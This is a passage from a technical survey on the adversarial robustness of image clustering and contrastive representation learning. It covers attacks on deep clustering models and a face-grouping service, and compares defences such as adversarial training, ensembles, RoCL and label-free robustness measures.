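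### Why attacked images end up in a few clusters

Under the attack, most images end up in a few large clusters, and the rest form small groups. When Chhabra and colleagues attacked SPICE on STL-10, for example, the model put most of the images in its "cat" cluster, and its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.16.

The attack's loss probably explains this. The distance between two lists of probabilities is largest, at $\sqrt2$, when the model switches from assigning probability 1 to one cluster to assigning probability 1 to any other. A generator that has learned to make the model classify images as cats can therefore use the same method on nine of the ten classes, and needs a different one only for images of cats.

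After the attack, CC had an accuracy of 0.10 and an NMI of 0.01 on CIFAR-10. This is close to a total collapse, since a model that puts every image from ten equally large classes in one cluster has an accuracy of 0.10 and an NMI of 0.

A defender might notice such a collapse by monitoring cluster sizes, which requires no labels. For example, the cat cluster might normally receive a tenth of the images and suddenly receive most of them. But the sizes would barely change if an attacker altered only a few images. Chhabra and colleagues also describe a targeted version of their attack, in which the attacker picks the destination cluster. An attacker could use it to spread the altered images across clusters, which would keep the sizes looking normal.

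### The attack on Face++

Face++ is a commercial service that groups photographs by the person in them. It returns only the groups, without probabilities, so Chhabra and colleagues couldn't use it to train the generator. Instead, they trained CC on a public collection of faces as a surrogate, trained the generator against that model, and sent the perturbed photographs to Face++.

Each test used ten photographs of each of 28 people, 280 in all, and the results are averages over ten random selections. The attack lowered NMI from about 0.97 to about 0.62. The collapse appeared here too, with most of the attacked faces assigned to the groups belonging to two of the people.

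An NMI of 0.62 is closer to chance than it appears because the test is so small. With only ten photographs per person, even a random grouping partly matches the true one. Dividing the 280 photographs at random into 28 equal groups would give an NMI of about 0.37. Relative to that baseline, the attack removed more than half of the service's advantage over random grouping.

The surrogate had trained on the whole collection, including the photographs used in the test, which assumes more access than an attacker would usually have. The test also differs from those on the other models because Face++ groups the photographs in an album jointly. Every photograph in the attacked album was perturbed, so the perturbations could have affected the grouping step as well as the recognition of individual faces. The experiment can't separate these effects because nobody outside the company knows which algorithm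 Face++ uses.

### An anomaly detector as a defence

A defender could also leave the clustering model unchanged and try to filter out attacked images before clustering. Chhabra and colleagues tested SSD, a detector that learns an embedding from unlabelled images and flags new images whose embeddings lie unusually far from the rest. They took 8,000 test images from each dataset, perturbed each image with probability one half, and repeated this 100 times.

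SSD caught 11.7% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, 19.4% on CIFAR-100 and 11.7% on STL-10, about one in seven on average. The main results don't include the share of unaltered images it flagged by mistake. If it also flagged one in seven of those, it would be no better than picking images at random.

To explain the low detection rate, Chhabra and colleagues plotted clean and attacked images along their first three principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The two groups overlapped almost completely. The overlap is weak evidence that the attacked images are hard to detect, because a small perturbation would hardly show up in those directions. A detector could still find the perturbation in directions where natural images vary little.

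### Training against the generator

In a footnote, Chhabra and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to perturb images with the trained generators and minimise the clustering loss on those images too. This would be adversarial training in the usual sense. They describe it as simple but computationally demanding, and didn't try it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment for RUC, SCAN or the other models they attacked.

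The nearest attempt is Huang and colleagues' work on multi-view clustering. Their model computes an embedding for each view of an item, such as a photograph from one angle, and a common embedding for the item. Their generator tries to change both kinds of embedding, because an attack on the views alone may leave the common embedding unchanged, while an attack on the common embedding alone may affect only some of the views.

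Their defence adds perturbed views to the training data and a contrastive loss on those views. An extended version also limits how much information the perturbed input gives about the final cluster assignment, using a conditional measure so that the model can meet the limit without ignoring its input. Huang and colleagues report that the defence is effective against their attack. This is encouraging for defence against learned attacks in general, but it leaves open whether the method would work for SCAN or RUC, which cluster single images and can't compare one view of an item with another.

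Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Kernel Clustering*, trained a generator to attack eleven clustering methods that combine several measures of similarity. The attack was effective even though four of the methods were meant to be robust.

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026), Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues still described the security of such models as "largely underexplored". They studied a different threat, in which the attacker plants a visible pattern in a small share of the training images. If the pattern survives the random alterations used in contrastive learning, it becomes a strong cue, and adding it to a new image can change that image's cluster. Their defence trains a second model to imitate the first on a small set of trustworthy images. This recovers much of the lost performance but doesn't remove the attack's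 effect entirely.

RUC would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, because its trusted labels could replace $y$ in the min-max objective. An attack would perturb each trusted image to push it out of its assigned cluster, and the network would learn to keep it in. How well this works would depend on how many of the trusted labels are correct. With the hybrid rule, Park and colleagues found that about 94% were correct on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but only 64% on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones. On that version of CIFAR-100, the network would be trained to keep more than a third of the trusted images in the wrong cluster.

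The generator would also have to keep learning as the clustering model changed. Otherwise, the defence might work only against that one generator, a risk illustrated by ALRDC's lower accuracy under a fresh attack. A convincing test would train a new generator on the finished model, keep every perturbation within a strict limit, and report the undefended model's accuracy under the same limit.

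## Embeddings that are clustered after training

The deep clustering models described so far learn their clusters during training. Another common approach is to train an encoder first and cluster its embeddings afterwards. In deep metric learning, a network is trained on examples that people have marked as the same or different, so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how alike the items are. An algorithm such as k-means can then group new items, even from classes that were not in the training data. For example, a network trained on labelled photographs of 100 bird species might help sort photographs of 100 other species.

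Training therefore uses true labels. Only the later clustering is unsupervised, because the defender has no labels for the images that users will cluster.

### How a network learns distances

The triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) used to recognise and cluster faces, compares an anchor image $x$ with a positive $x^+$ from the same class and a negative $x^-$ from another. With $d$ for the distance between embeddings, the usual form is

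$$\max\big(0,\ d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+m\big)$$

The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin $m$. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, writes it differently:

$$d(x,x^+)+\max\big(0,\ m-d(x,x^-)\big)$$

If the positive is 0.5 away, the negative is 1.5 away and the margin is 0.2, the usual loss is 0, but Ke's is 0.5. Ke's version therefore keeps pulling images of the same class together even when the positive is already closer than the negative.

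In the experiments, Ke used a loss without triplets. *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2020) gives each class a learned vector, its proxy, and compares every proxy with all the images in a batch. With the symbols slightly changed, *Smooth Proxy-Anchor Loss for Noisy Metric Learning* (2020) writes this loss as

$$\frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{p\in P^+}\log\Big(1+\sum_{x\in X_p^+}e^{-a(s(x,p)-m)}\Big)+\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\Big(1+\sum_{x\in X_p^-}e^{a(s(x,p)+m)}\Big)$$

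Here $P$ is the set of proxies, $P^+$ is the subset whose classes appear in the batch, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between an embedding and a proxy. The left-hand part pulls the images $X_p^+$ towards the proxy of their own class, and the right-hand part pushes all other images $X_p^-$ away from it. Images that are far from their own proxy or close to another class's proxy move the most.

### Why clustering gives an attacker more room

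Many systems compare a new image with stored templates. A face-recognition system, for instance, may store one embedding for each employee, and the attacker can't change these embeddings. Clustering has no templates, so it measures distances only between new images. Ke argues that this makes clustering harder to defend, because the attacker can alter both images in a pair.

Suppose an anchor's embedding is at 0 on a line, its positive at −1 and its negative at 2, and an attack can shift any embedding by $r$. If only the anchor moves, the negative becomes nearer than the positive once $r$ exceeds 0.5. If all three move, the distance to the positive grows to $1+2r$ and the distance to the negative shrinks to $2-2r$, so $r$ only has to exceed 0.25.

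The argument assumes that the attacker controls many of the images. For someone who can alter only one photograph in an album of thousands, the embeddings are almost as fixed as templates.

Undefended models are also vulnerable when the templates are fixed. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two models that locate a photograph by finding the most similar one in a database. The attacker could change only the new photograph, by at most 1/255 per pixel, yet the models' top match was correct for at most 0.2% of photographs.

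### Perturbing all three images in training

With all three images under attack, the min-max objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|,\|\delta^+\|,\|\delta^-\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x^++\delta^+),\,h(x^-+\delta^-)\big)\Big]$$

Ke states this objective as the problem to solve, but trains with substitutes for it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already found in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* that adapting adversarial training directly makes such networks collapse. One reason may be that collapse is an easier way to reduce the triplet loss under a strong attack. If every image has the same embedding, both distances are zero and the usual loss equals $m$, whatever the attacker does. If the network separates its images, a strong attack can push the loss well above $m$.

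Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, avoided this by stopping the attack early. They defined a triplet's hardness as $d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)$ and perturbed all three images only until the hardness reached a chosen target. They measured Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. On unperturbed photographs of birds, Recall@1 was 0.8% with a target of 0 and 36.8% with a target of $-m/2$, compared with 53.9% without a defence. Their preferred version strengthens the attack during training by raising the target as the training loss falls.

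Perturbing all three images in a triplet at once may also weaken the attack. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, found that this shifts each embedding less than alternating between batches that perturb the anchor and batches that perturb the other two images. Their alternating attack was so strong that training with it reduced clean Recall@1 to 0.8%, until they added a limit that weakens the attack when collapse is near. With the limit, clean Recall@1 was 34.9%, the same as for Zhou and Patel's method. Under an attack that moves an image's embedding as far as possible, Recall@1 was 21.6%, compared with 17.9% for Zhou and Patel's method.

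Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, judged that perturbing every image jointly would take too much computation, because the loss for one image depends on the others. They perturbed only the positive, using a one-step attack. On the bird photographs, with a loss that compares pairs, this raised Recall@1 under a five-iteration PGD attack from 3.9% to 20.3% and lowered clean Recall@1 only from 59.1% to 58.2%. Their perturbation budget was about 2.6/255, much smaller than the 8/255 in the other two studies.

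None of these studies reports how well an algorithm clusters perturbed images, so Ke was right to see a gap. Training Panum and colleagues' defence requires only the class labels of the training images, which Ke's method also uses. Ke nevertheless dismisses the defence because, Ke says, its training needs labelled templates, which clustering lacks. Ke could have clustered the embeddings from Panum and colleagues' network but doesn't report doing so.

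### The embedding in place of the label

Ke instead adapted four defences designed for classifiers, replacing the label $y$ with the network's own embedding $h(x)$:

- Adversarial training perturbs an image to move its embedding away from $h(x)$, then trains on the perturbed image.
- Mix-up blends pairs of images, as RUC does, but uses the same blend of their embeddings as the target. It involves no attack.
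- Interpolated adversarial training adds blends of perturbed images to mix-up.
- TRADES keeps the metric loss on clean images and adds a term that holds the perturbed embedding close to the clean one.

A label such as "cat" stays the same during training, but the embedding $h(x)$ changes with every update. An update that brings the perturbed embedding closer to its target also moves the target. Ke warns that this could prevent training from converging, especially with mix-up, where the target combines two moving embeddings.

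Ke doesn't test this explanation. A frozen copy of the encoder, like the one Kira and colleagues use, would provide a fixed target for comparison. The clean scores suggest that training mostly converged. On Ke's bird photographs, all four adapted defences had a clean Recall@1 between 51% and 56%, compared with 53% without a defence. The main exception was adversarial training on car photographs, where clean Recall@1 fell from 51% to 40%.

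The evidence of slow convergence is better for an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues. They moved each of the three embeddings in a triplet as far as possible from its clean position, then trained on the result. They blame the slow convergence on the direction of the attack, which can carry an embedding towards any class. Suppose cats have embeddings near 0 and dogs near 4, and the attack moves a cat to 6. Pushing the dog at 4 away from that cat sends it towards 0, where the other cats are. When Zhou and Patel tested this method on bird photographs, clean Recall@1 was 37.1% with 8 attack iterations and 8.5% with 32.

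Zhou and colleagues address the problem by giving the attack a definite direction. It pulls the positive and negative towards each other, and the network learns to separate them. The attack also uses $h(x)$ less directly, so we can't tell from the improvement whether aimless perturbations or moving targets were the bigger problem.

### Training an ensemble

Ke's own proposal, ensemble adversarial training, trains several networks together:

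1. Divide the training data at random into $N$ equal parts.
2. Give each of $N$ networks all the parts except one, with a different part missing each time.
3. Perturb each network's training images using gradients from all $N$ networks.
4. Train the network on a weighted sum of its metric losses on the clean and perturbed images.

Leaving out a different part of the data for each network is meant to make the networks differ, so that one perturbation is less likely to work against all of them. Adding networks makes their training sets more alike. Any two networks share half of their training data when there are three, and would share eight ninths if there were ten.

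The attack in step 3 is a form of PGD:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(h_i(x^t),h_i(x)\big)\Big)$$

Ke describes this as sharing the ensemble's "robustness statistics" with each network. In practice, the networks share the gradients used to build the perturbed images, but not their weights.

Ke describes the attack as starting at the clean image, where the gradient of the squared distance between embeddings is zero, so the attack could not change the image. Ke must have used a different loss or a random start, but doesn't say which.

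### Scores before and after the attack

Ke tested three collections: CUB200 (birds), CARS196 (cars) and In-Shop (clothing). The test classes differed from the training classes. Both the training and test attacks used 10 iterations, with a budget of 16/255 in training and 8/255 in testing. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent, first without an attack and then with one, for MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network.

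| Defence | CUB200 | CARS196 | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 7.2 | 51.4 / 5.5 | 61.0 / 16.3 |
| Adversarial training | 53.2 / 18.0 | 40.0 / 14.2 | 57.3 / 38.1 |
| Mix-up | 51.7 / 8.8 | 45.0 / 7.3 | 60.8 / 16.7 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 51.4 / 12.3 | 56.0 / 14.4 | 58.0 / 38.3 |
| TRADES | 55.9 / 10.8 | 58.6 / 6.6 | 63.4 / 11.4 |
| Ensemble | 52.8 / 24.0 | 54.7 / 22.8 | 58.7 / 43.2 |

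The ensemble had the highest score under attack on all three datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy. With a larger network, BN-Inception, its Recall@1 under attack on CUB200 was 25.5%, compared with 21.8% for adversarial training. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier bird results, because Ke used a version of the dataset with about 6,000 photographs and Panum and colleagues used one with nearly 12,000.

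TRADES did best on clean images but gave little protection, and on In-Shop it did worse under attack than a model with no defence. Ke doesn't report the weight of the stability term, and too small a weight could explain both results.

Recall@1 depends only on the nearest neighbour, so it doesn't measure clustering. NMI does, and the results are less favourable on it. The bottom row shows roughly what a random division into equal groups would score, with as many groups as classes.

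| Defence | CUB200, NMI | CARS196, NMI | In-Shop, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Adversarial training | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.48 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Mix-up | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| TRADES | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Ensemble | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
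| Random groups | about 0.30 | about 0.14 | about 0.85 |

On CUB200, the attack reduces the undefended network to about the level of chance, and the ensemble keeps less than a third of the advantage over random groups that it has on clean images. On CARS196, the ensemble keeps more than half. The In-Shop scores are almost no use for judging clustering, because the test set has fewer than four images per class and random groups score nearly as well as the clean embeddings.

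### Whether the attack targeted the whole ensemble

At test time, each network in the ensemble predicts a label, and the ensemble outputs the most common one. Ke chose voting over averaging the embeddings because a vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow. But an attacker who knows all the networks can bypass the vote by adding up their gradients, as the training attack does.

Ke gives the attacker full knowledge of the model but doesn't state whether the test attack used every network in the ensemble. If it used only one, the others faced a transfer attack and could outvote the attacked network. The ensemble still did better when Ke tested more attack iterations and budgets up to 32/255, but a stronger attack on one network wouldn't show how the ensemble performs when all its networks are attacked.

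There is some reason for doubt in a result from Ke, who trained three networks separately and combined them by voting. Their Recall@1 under attack on CUB200 was 17.9%. If "separately" means without adversarial training, voting alone raised the score from 7.2% to about the 18.0% of a single adversarially trained network. The gain should have been smaller if the attack targeted all three networks at once. If the three were trained adversarially, voting did not improve on a single network.

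Ke's full method scored 24.0%, compared with 21.5% without the data split. Part of the improvement therefore comes from training the networks against a shared attack, provided the test was equally hard for every version.

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so counting the networks' votes requires first matching their clusters. Ke also doesn't explain how this was done, or how the NMI scores combine three sets of embeddings.

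### What the ensemble costs

Ke gives no running times, but the computation needed can be estimated from the algorithm. Zhou and Patel measure training computation in passes forward and backward through the network. A single network trained on clean and perturbed images needs 12 passes per image in each epoch, ten for the attack and two for learning.

If the ensemble also has three networks, each image belongs to the training sets of two of them, and every attack iteration needs a pass through all three. Building the perturbed image separately for each of the two networks takes 60 passes, and learning takes another four. Sharing one perturbed copy between them reduces the total from 64 to 34. Training therefore takes about three to five times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

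The ensemble takes three times the memory and computation of one network, plus the overhead of matching the clusters. Ke doesn't compare it with a single, larger network trained with the same resources, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

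## Contrastive learning with attacks on image identity

The encoders in the previous section needed class labels for training, but contrastive learning uses each image's identity in place of a label.

### The contrastive loss

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used version of contrastive learning. SimCLR alters each image in a batch twice, by random cropping, recolouring and blurring, to produce two views. The two views of an image form a positive pair, and the views of all other images in the batch are negatives. In a batch of $N$ images, each view has one positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives.

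The encoder turns each view into an embedding, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into the vector that enters the loss. SimCLR discards the head after training. The similarity of two views is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. If a view has similarity $s^+$ to its positive and $s^-_k$ to its negatives, its loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(s^-_k/\tau)}$$

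The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity count.

With one positive at a similarity of 0.8, two negatives at 0.2 and −0.1, and $\tau=0.5$, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 0.82. The positive therefore gets a probability of 4.95/7.26, or 0.68, and the loss is 0.38. With $\tau=0.1$, the probability would exceed 0.99, and the network would learn almost nothing from this view. If the encoder gave every image the same embedding, the probability would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10 at any temperature.

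A network can be good at this task and still learn poor embeddings. Chen and colleagues found that when they altered images in only one way, the network matched the views almost perfectly, but a classifier built on its embeddings did badly. They suspect that with cropping alone, the network compares colours, since two crops of one image usually have similar colours. Success at recognising perturbed images might be an equally poor measure of how useful the embeddings are.

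### How RoCL trains against the attack

Kim, Tack and Hwang proposed Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL) in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). As far as they knew, RoCL was the first attempt to train a robust network without any labels.

Each image has two views, $v$ and $v'$. The attack runs PGD on $v$, using the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss used to attack a classifier. In the example, if the perturbation lowers the similarity to the positive from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises the similarity to one negative from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of the correct partner falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.19. The negative now has a probability of 0.56, so the network matches $v$ to the wrong image.

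Let $\ell(v,P)$ be the contrastive loss of view $v$ with a set of positives $P$. When $P$ has several members, their exponentials are added together in both the numerator and the denominator. The min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(v+\delta,\{v'\}\big)\Big]$$

In practice, RoCL trains on a different loss, which adds the perturbed view $v^{\mathrm{adv}}=v+\delta$ to the positives:

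$$\ell\big(v,\{v',v^{\mathrm{adv}}\}\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(v^{\mathrm{adv}},\{v'\}\big)$$

Only the right-hand term matches the min-max objective, and Kim and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 1/256, so the left-hand term dominates. A weakness of the left-hand term is that it pulls hardest on whichever positive is already closest, because it adds the exponentials before taking the logarithm. If $v$ has a similarity of 0.8 to its clean partner and 0.3 to its perturbed copy, the perturbed copy gets only 27% of the pull. The choice of $\lambda$ seems to matter little, though, since robust accuracy stayed between 35% and 38% in shorter runs with values from 1/16 to 1/512.

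Each epoch used two clean views and one perturbed view of every image, so the proportion of adversarial examples was fixed. The training attack used 7 iterations and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training for 1,000 epochs took about 42 hours on two graphics cards.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

An encoder trained this way can't predict classes. Kim and colleagues therefore used linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder and uses labels to train a single linear layer on its embeddings. They then attacked the encoder and linear layer together with 20 iterations of PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18.

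| Training | Labels used for the encoder | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | no | 91.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| RoCL | no | 83.7 | 40.3 | 9.6 |
| RoCL, last layer trained on PGD examples | no | 80.4 | 47.7 | 15.5 |
| Supervised adversarial training | yes | 81.6 | 44.5 | 14.5 |
| TRADES | yes | 77.0 | 48.0 | 22.6 |

The contrastive loss gives no protection by itself. SimCLR fails almost completely under attack, as does a version that uses labels to choose the positive pairs. With an ordinary linear layer, RoCL's accuracy under attack comes within about 4 points of supervised adversarial training's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher.

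Training the last layer on PGD examples gives RoCL higher robust accuracy than supervised adversarial training, but only with this network. With the larger ResNet-50, this version of RoCL reached 45.3%, compared with 46.8% for supervised adversarial training and 53.5% for TRADES.

It is also doubtful whether the attack has to target the image's identity. Kim and colleagues tried an attack that only maximises the squared distance between the vectors of the two views, without using any other images. Training against it gave practically the same robust accuracy as RoCL (40.1%) and a clean accuracy almost 5 points higher (88.4%). At 16/255, its robust accuracy was slightly lower than RoCL's, at 7.9% against 9.6%. But the choice of distance matters a great deal, since training against an attack on cosine similarity gave a robust accuracy of only 9.3%.

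More PGD iterations barely lowered RoCL's robust accuracy, which was still 39.7% after 100. It fell much more under AutoAttack, a set of several attacks with no settings to tune, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They trained the last layer on clean images in both rows.

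| Encoder | Clean | PGD, 20 iterations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.9 | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 |

AutoAttack lowers RoCL's accuracy by a further 11 points but the supervised encoder's by only 2, which widens the gap between them from 5 points to 14. PGD had therefore made label-free training look much closer to supervised training than it was.

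### Unseen attacks and other datasets

All the defended networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Kim and colleagues also tested them against attacks with a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) budget and attacks with an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Training | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 7.84 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 15.3 | 2.1 | 41.5 | 25.8 |
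| RoCL | 66.4 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 72.3 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 55.7 |
| TRADES | 68.1 | 57.9 | 62.9 | 53.8 |

RoCL does best in three of the four tests, by more than 20 points at the larger $\ell_1$ budget. It loses to both supervised methods at the smaller $\ell_2$ budget. (The paper's text places this exception at the smaller $\ell_1$ budget, but its table doesn't support that.)

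RoCL's advantage may partly reflect weak attacks. Doubling the $\ell_2$ budget lowers its accuracy by less than 3 points, compared with 13 for supervised adversarial training. Fan and colleagues note that when a larger budget no longer makes PGD more successful, unreliable gradients may be the cause. An undefended supervised network also kept an accuracy of 13% at the larger $\ell_2$ budget, although PGD with the $\ell_\infty$ budget had reduced it to zero. RoCL's lead at these budgets is uncertain because no AutoAttack results are available for them.

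Kim and colleagues also used images perturbed against RoCL to attack the supervised networks. The identity attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of supervised adversarial training to 47.3%, while PGD through RoCL's classifier reduced it only to 69.8%. Doubling the identity attack's perturbation to 16/255 reduced accuracy no further (47.4%), so the perturbation can't explain all of the drop. The identity attack starts from views that RoCL has already cropped and recoloured, and these changes alone may have lowered the supervised networks' accuracy.

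Kim and colleagues tested transfer between datasets by freezing an encoder trained on one dataset and fitting a linear layer on another. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 gave 73.9% clean accuracy and 18.6% robust accuracy, and transfer in the other direction gave 45.8% and 15.3%. Both results were slightly better than those Shafahi and colleagues had reported for a larger supervised network, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than half of what RoCL achieved after training on CIFAR-10 itself.

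Fan and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they moved encoders from CIFAR-10 to STL-10. RoCL and supervised adversarial training had nearly the same clean accuracy, about 55%, but RoCL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.7%, compared with 22.3% for the supervised encoder.

Some theory supports the hope that robustness will transfer. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, proved an upper bound on the average adversarial risk on later tasks that depends on the adversarial risk of the label-free training task. Because the bound is on an average, the risk on a particular task can still be much higher.

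### What linear evaluation hides

RoCL trains its encoder without labels, but it trains the last layer on the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The reported accuracy depends on both the encoder and the last layer, and using a different last layer can change it a lot.

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, $u$ and $w$, and places every cat at $(-3,-1)$ and every dog at $(3,1)$. An attack on the image can shift $u$ by up to 4 but $w$ by only up to 0.5. A linear layer fitted to clean embeddings will tend to use the score $3u+w$, because the vector $(3,1)$ points from the cats to the dogs. A dog's score is 10, and the attack can lower it by 12.5, so the layer can be made to classify every dog as a cat and, by symmetry, every cat as a dog. A layer trained on attacked images can learn to use $w$ alone, which never falls below 0.5 for a dog or rises above $-0.5$ for a cat. Robust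 accuracy then rises from 0% to 100% with the same encoder.

Kim and colleagues found that training the linear layer on PGD examples, which they call robust linear evaluation, raised RoCL's robust accuracy by 7.4 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 3.3 points. The attack requires labels, as does the layer, so part of the resulting robustness comes from supervised adversarial training. Training the layer this way also helps other encoders. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with such a layer, robust accuracy under PGD was 43.1% for RoCL and 46.8% for the supervised encoder.

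The result with a clean layer is more relevant to clustering. In the example, k-means with two clusters has the same boundary as the clean layer, $3u+w=0$, and without labels nothing makes it favor $w$. Even the clean layer has an advantage over k-means, because it is trained with labels that indicate which differences between images matter. Kim and colleagues don't report how well RoCL's embeddings cluster, with or without an attack.

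Many users adapt an encoder by retraining the whole network instead of adding a layer. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) lists both full retraining and linear evaluation as common methods. Linear evaluation can't predict the result of full retraining. The 14-point gap disappeared after Fan and colleagues retrained all layers with supervised adversarial training. The network that started from RoCL then scored 47.9% under AutoAttack, and the one that started from the supervised encoder scored 46.2%.

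### Measuring robustness without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, proposed robustness measures that need neither labels nor a last layer. The measures compare how far an attack moves an image's embedding with the distances between embeddings of different images, so an encoder can't improve its score by shrinking all its embeddings.

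Breakaway risk is the probability that an image $x$, after the attack that moves its embedding farthest, ends up closer to another random image $x'$ than to its own original:

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,d(h(\hat x),h(x'))<d(h(\hat x),h(x))\,\big]$$

where $\hat x$ is the attacked image and $d$ the distance between embeddings. The risk can look deceptively small. In a collection of 100,000 other images, a risk of 0.25% means that about 250 of them are closer to the attacked image than its original is. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of attacked images whose nearest clean neighbour is still their own original.

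Overlap risk is the share of image pairs whose embeddings pass each other when an attacker moves them towards each other. Suppose one embedding is at 0 on a line and the other is at 3. If the attack can move each by 1, they reach 1 and 2 and stay in order. If it can move each by 2, they pass each other, and the image that started at 3 is now closer to 0 than the image that started there. The adversarial margin is the remaining gap divided by the original distance, with the gap counted as negative if the embeddings have passed each other. It is 1/3 when each moves by 1 and −1/3 when each moves by 2.

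Petrov and Kwiatkowska first measured six undefended encoders trained without labels, and none was best on every measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk (34%) but the highest breakaway risk (0.41%), about ten times that of a later version of SimCLR.

They then trained MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, for ten more epochs on perturbed images. They compared three attacks, which moved an image's embedding towards that of another image, moved it away from the original embedding, or raised the contrastive loss. They also perturbed pictures of cats to imitate the embeddings of dogs, and the reverse, and counted how often this fooled a linear classifier that the attack hadn't used. All figures are in per cent.

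| Measure | Undefended | Towards another image | Away from the original | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet | 67.4 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 57.2 |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0 | 17.0 | 35.6 | 64.4 |
| Overlap risk | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation succeeds, 3 iterations | 34.2 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Imitation succeeds, 50 iterations | 76.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 71.9 |

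The label-free measures improve greatly, but the practical benefit nearly disappears when the attacker takes 50 iterations. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the successful images then look distorted, so a person might notice them.

The overlap risk of zero is less impressive than it looks because the test used only ten steps of 0.001. Each pixel was allowed to change by 0.05 but could move at most 0.01 from its random starting point. More steps make a large difference. For the encoder in the "towards another image" column, ten iterations of an attack away from the original typically moved an embedding less than almost any distance between the embeddings of two images. Fifty iterations moved it farther than 75% of those distances.

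Petrov and Kwiatkowska also calculated guarantees that don't depend on any particular attack. Adding random noise to an image many times and taking the most common prediction gives a classifier whose answer provably stays the same within some Euclidean radius of the image. At a radius of 0.935, the share of images with a guaranteed correct answer was three times as high after adversarial training. This is better evidence of a real gain than the overlap risk, though it applies only to the classifier with added noise. For graph encoders, *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) derives a guarantee from cosine similarity without using labels.

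The same training worked less well on MoCo v3, which uses a transformer network. Overlap risk fell from 63% to between 4% and 10%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.3 points. But breakaway risk rose, and the imitation attack with ten iterations succeeded in 75% to 78% of cases, up from 52%. Anyone looking only at overlap risk would have chosen the more vulnerable encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low.

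Breakaway risk improved for both encoders, but it isn't a reliable guide either. Among the undefended encoders, SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, yet ten iterations of the imitation attack fooled its classifier in 75% of cases. The attack fooled SimSiam's classifier in only 52%, although SimSiam's breakaway risk was almost four times as high. One reason may be that the measure counts every confusion between images equally. It counts a cat image that moves next to another cat, which does no harm to a classifier, and misses one that stays nearest to its original, even though that image can still cross the boundary to the dogs.

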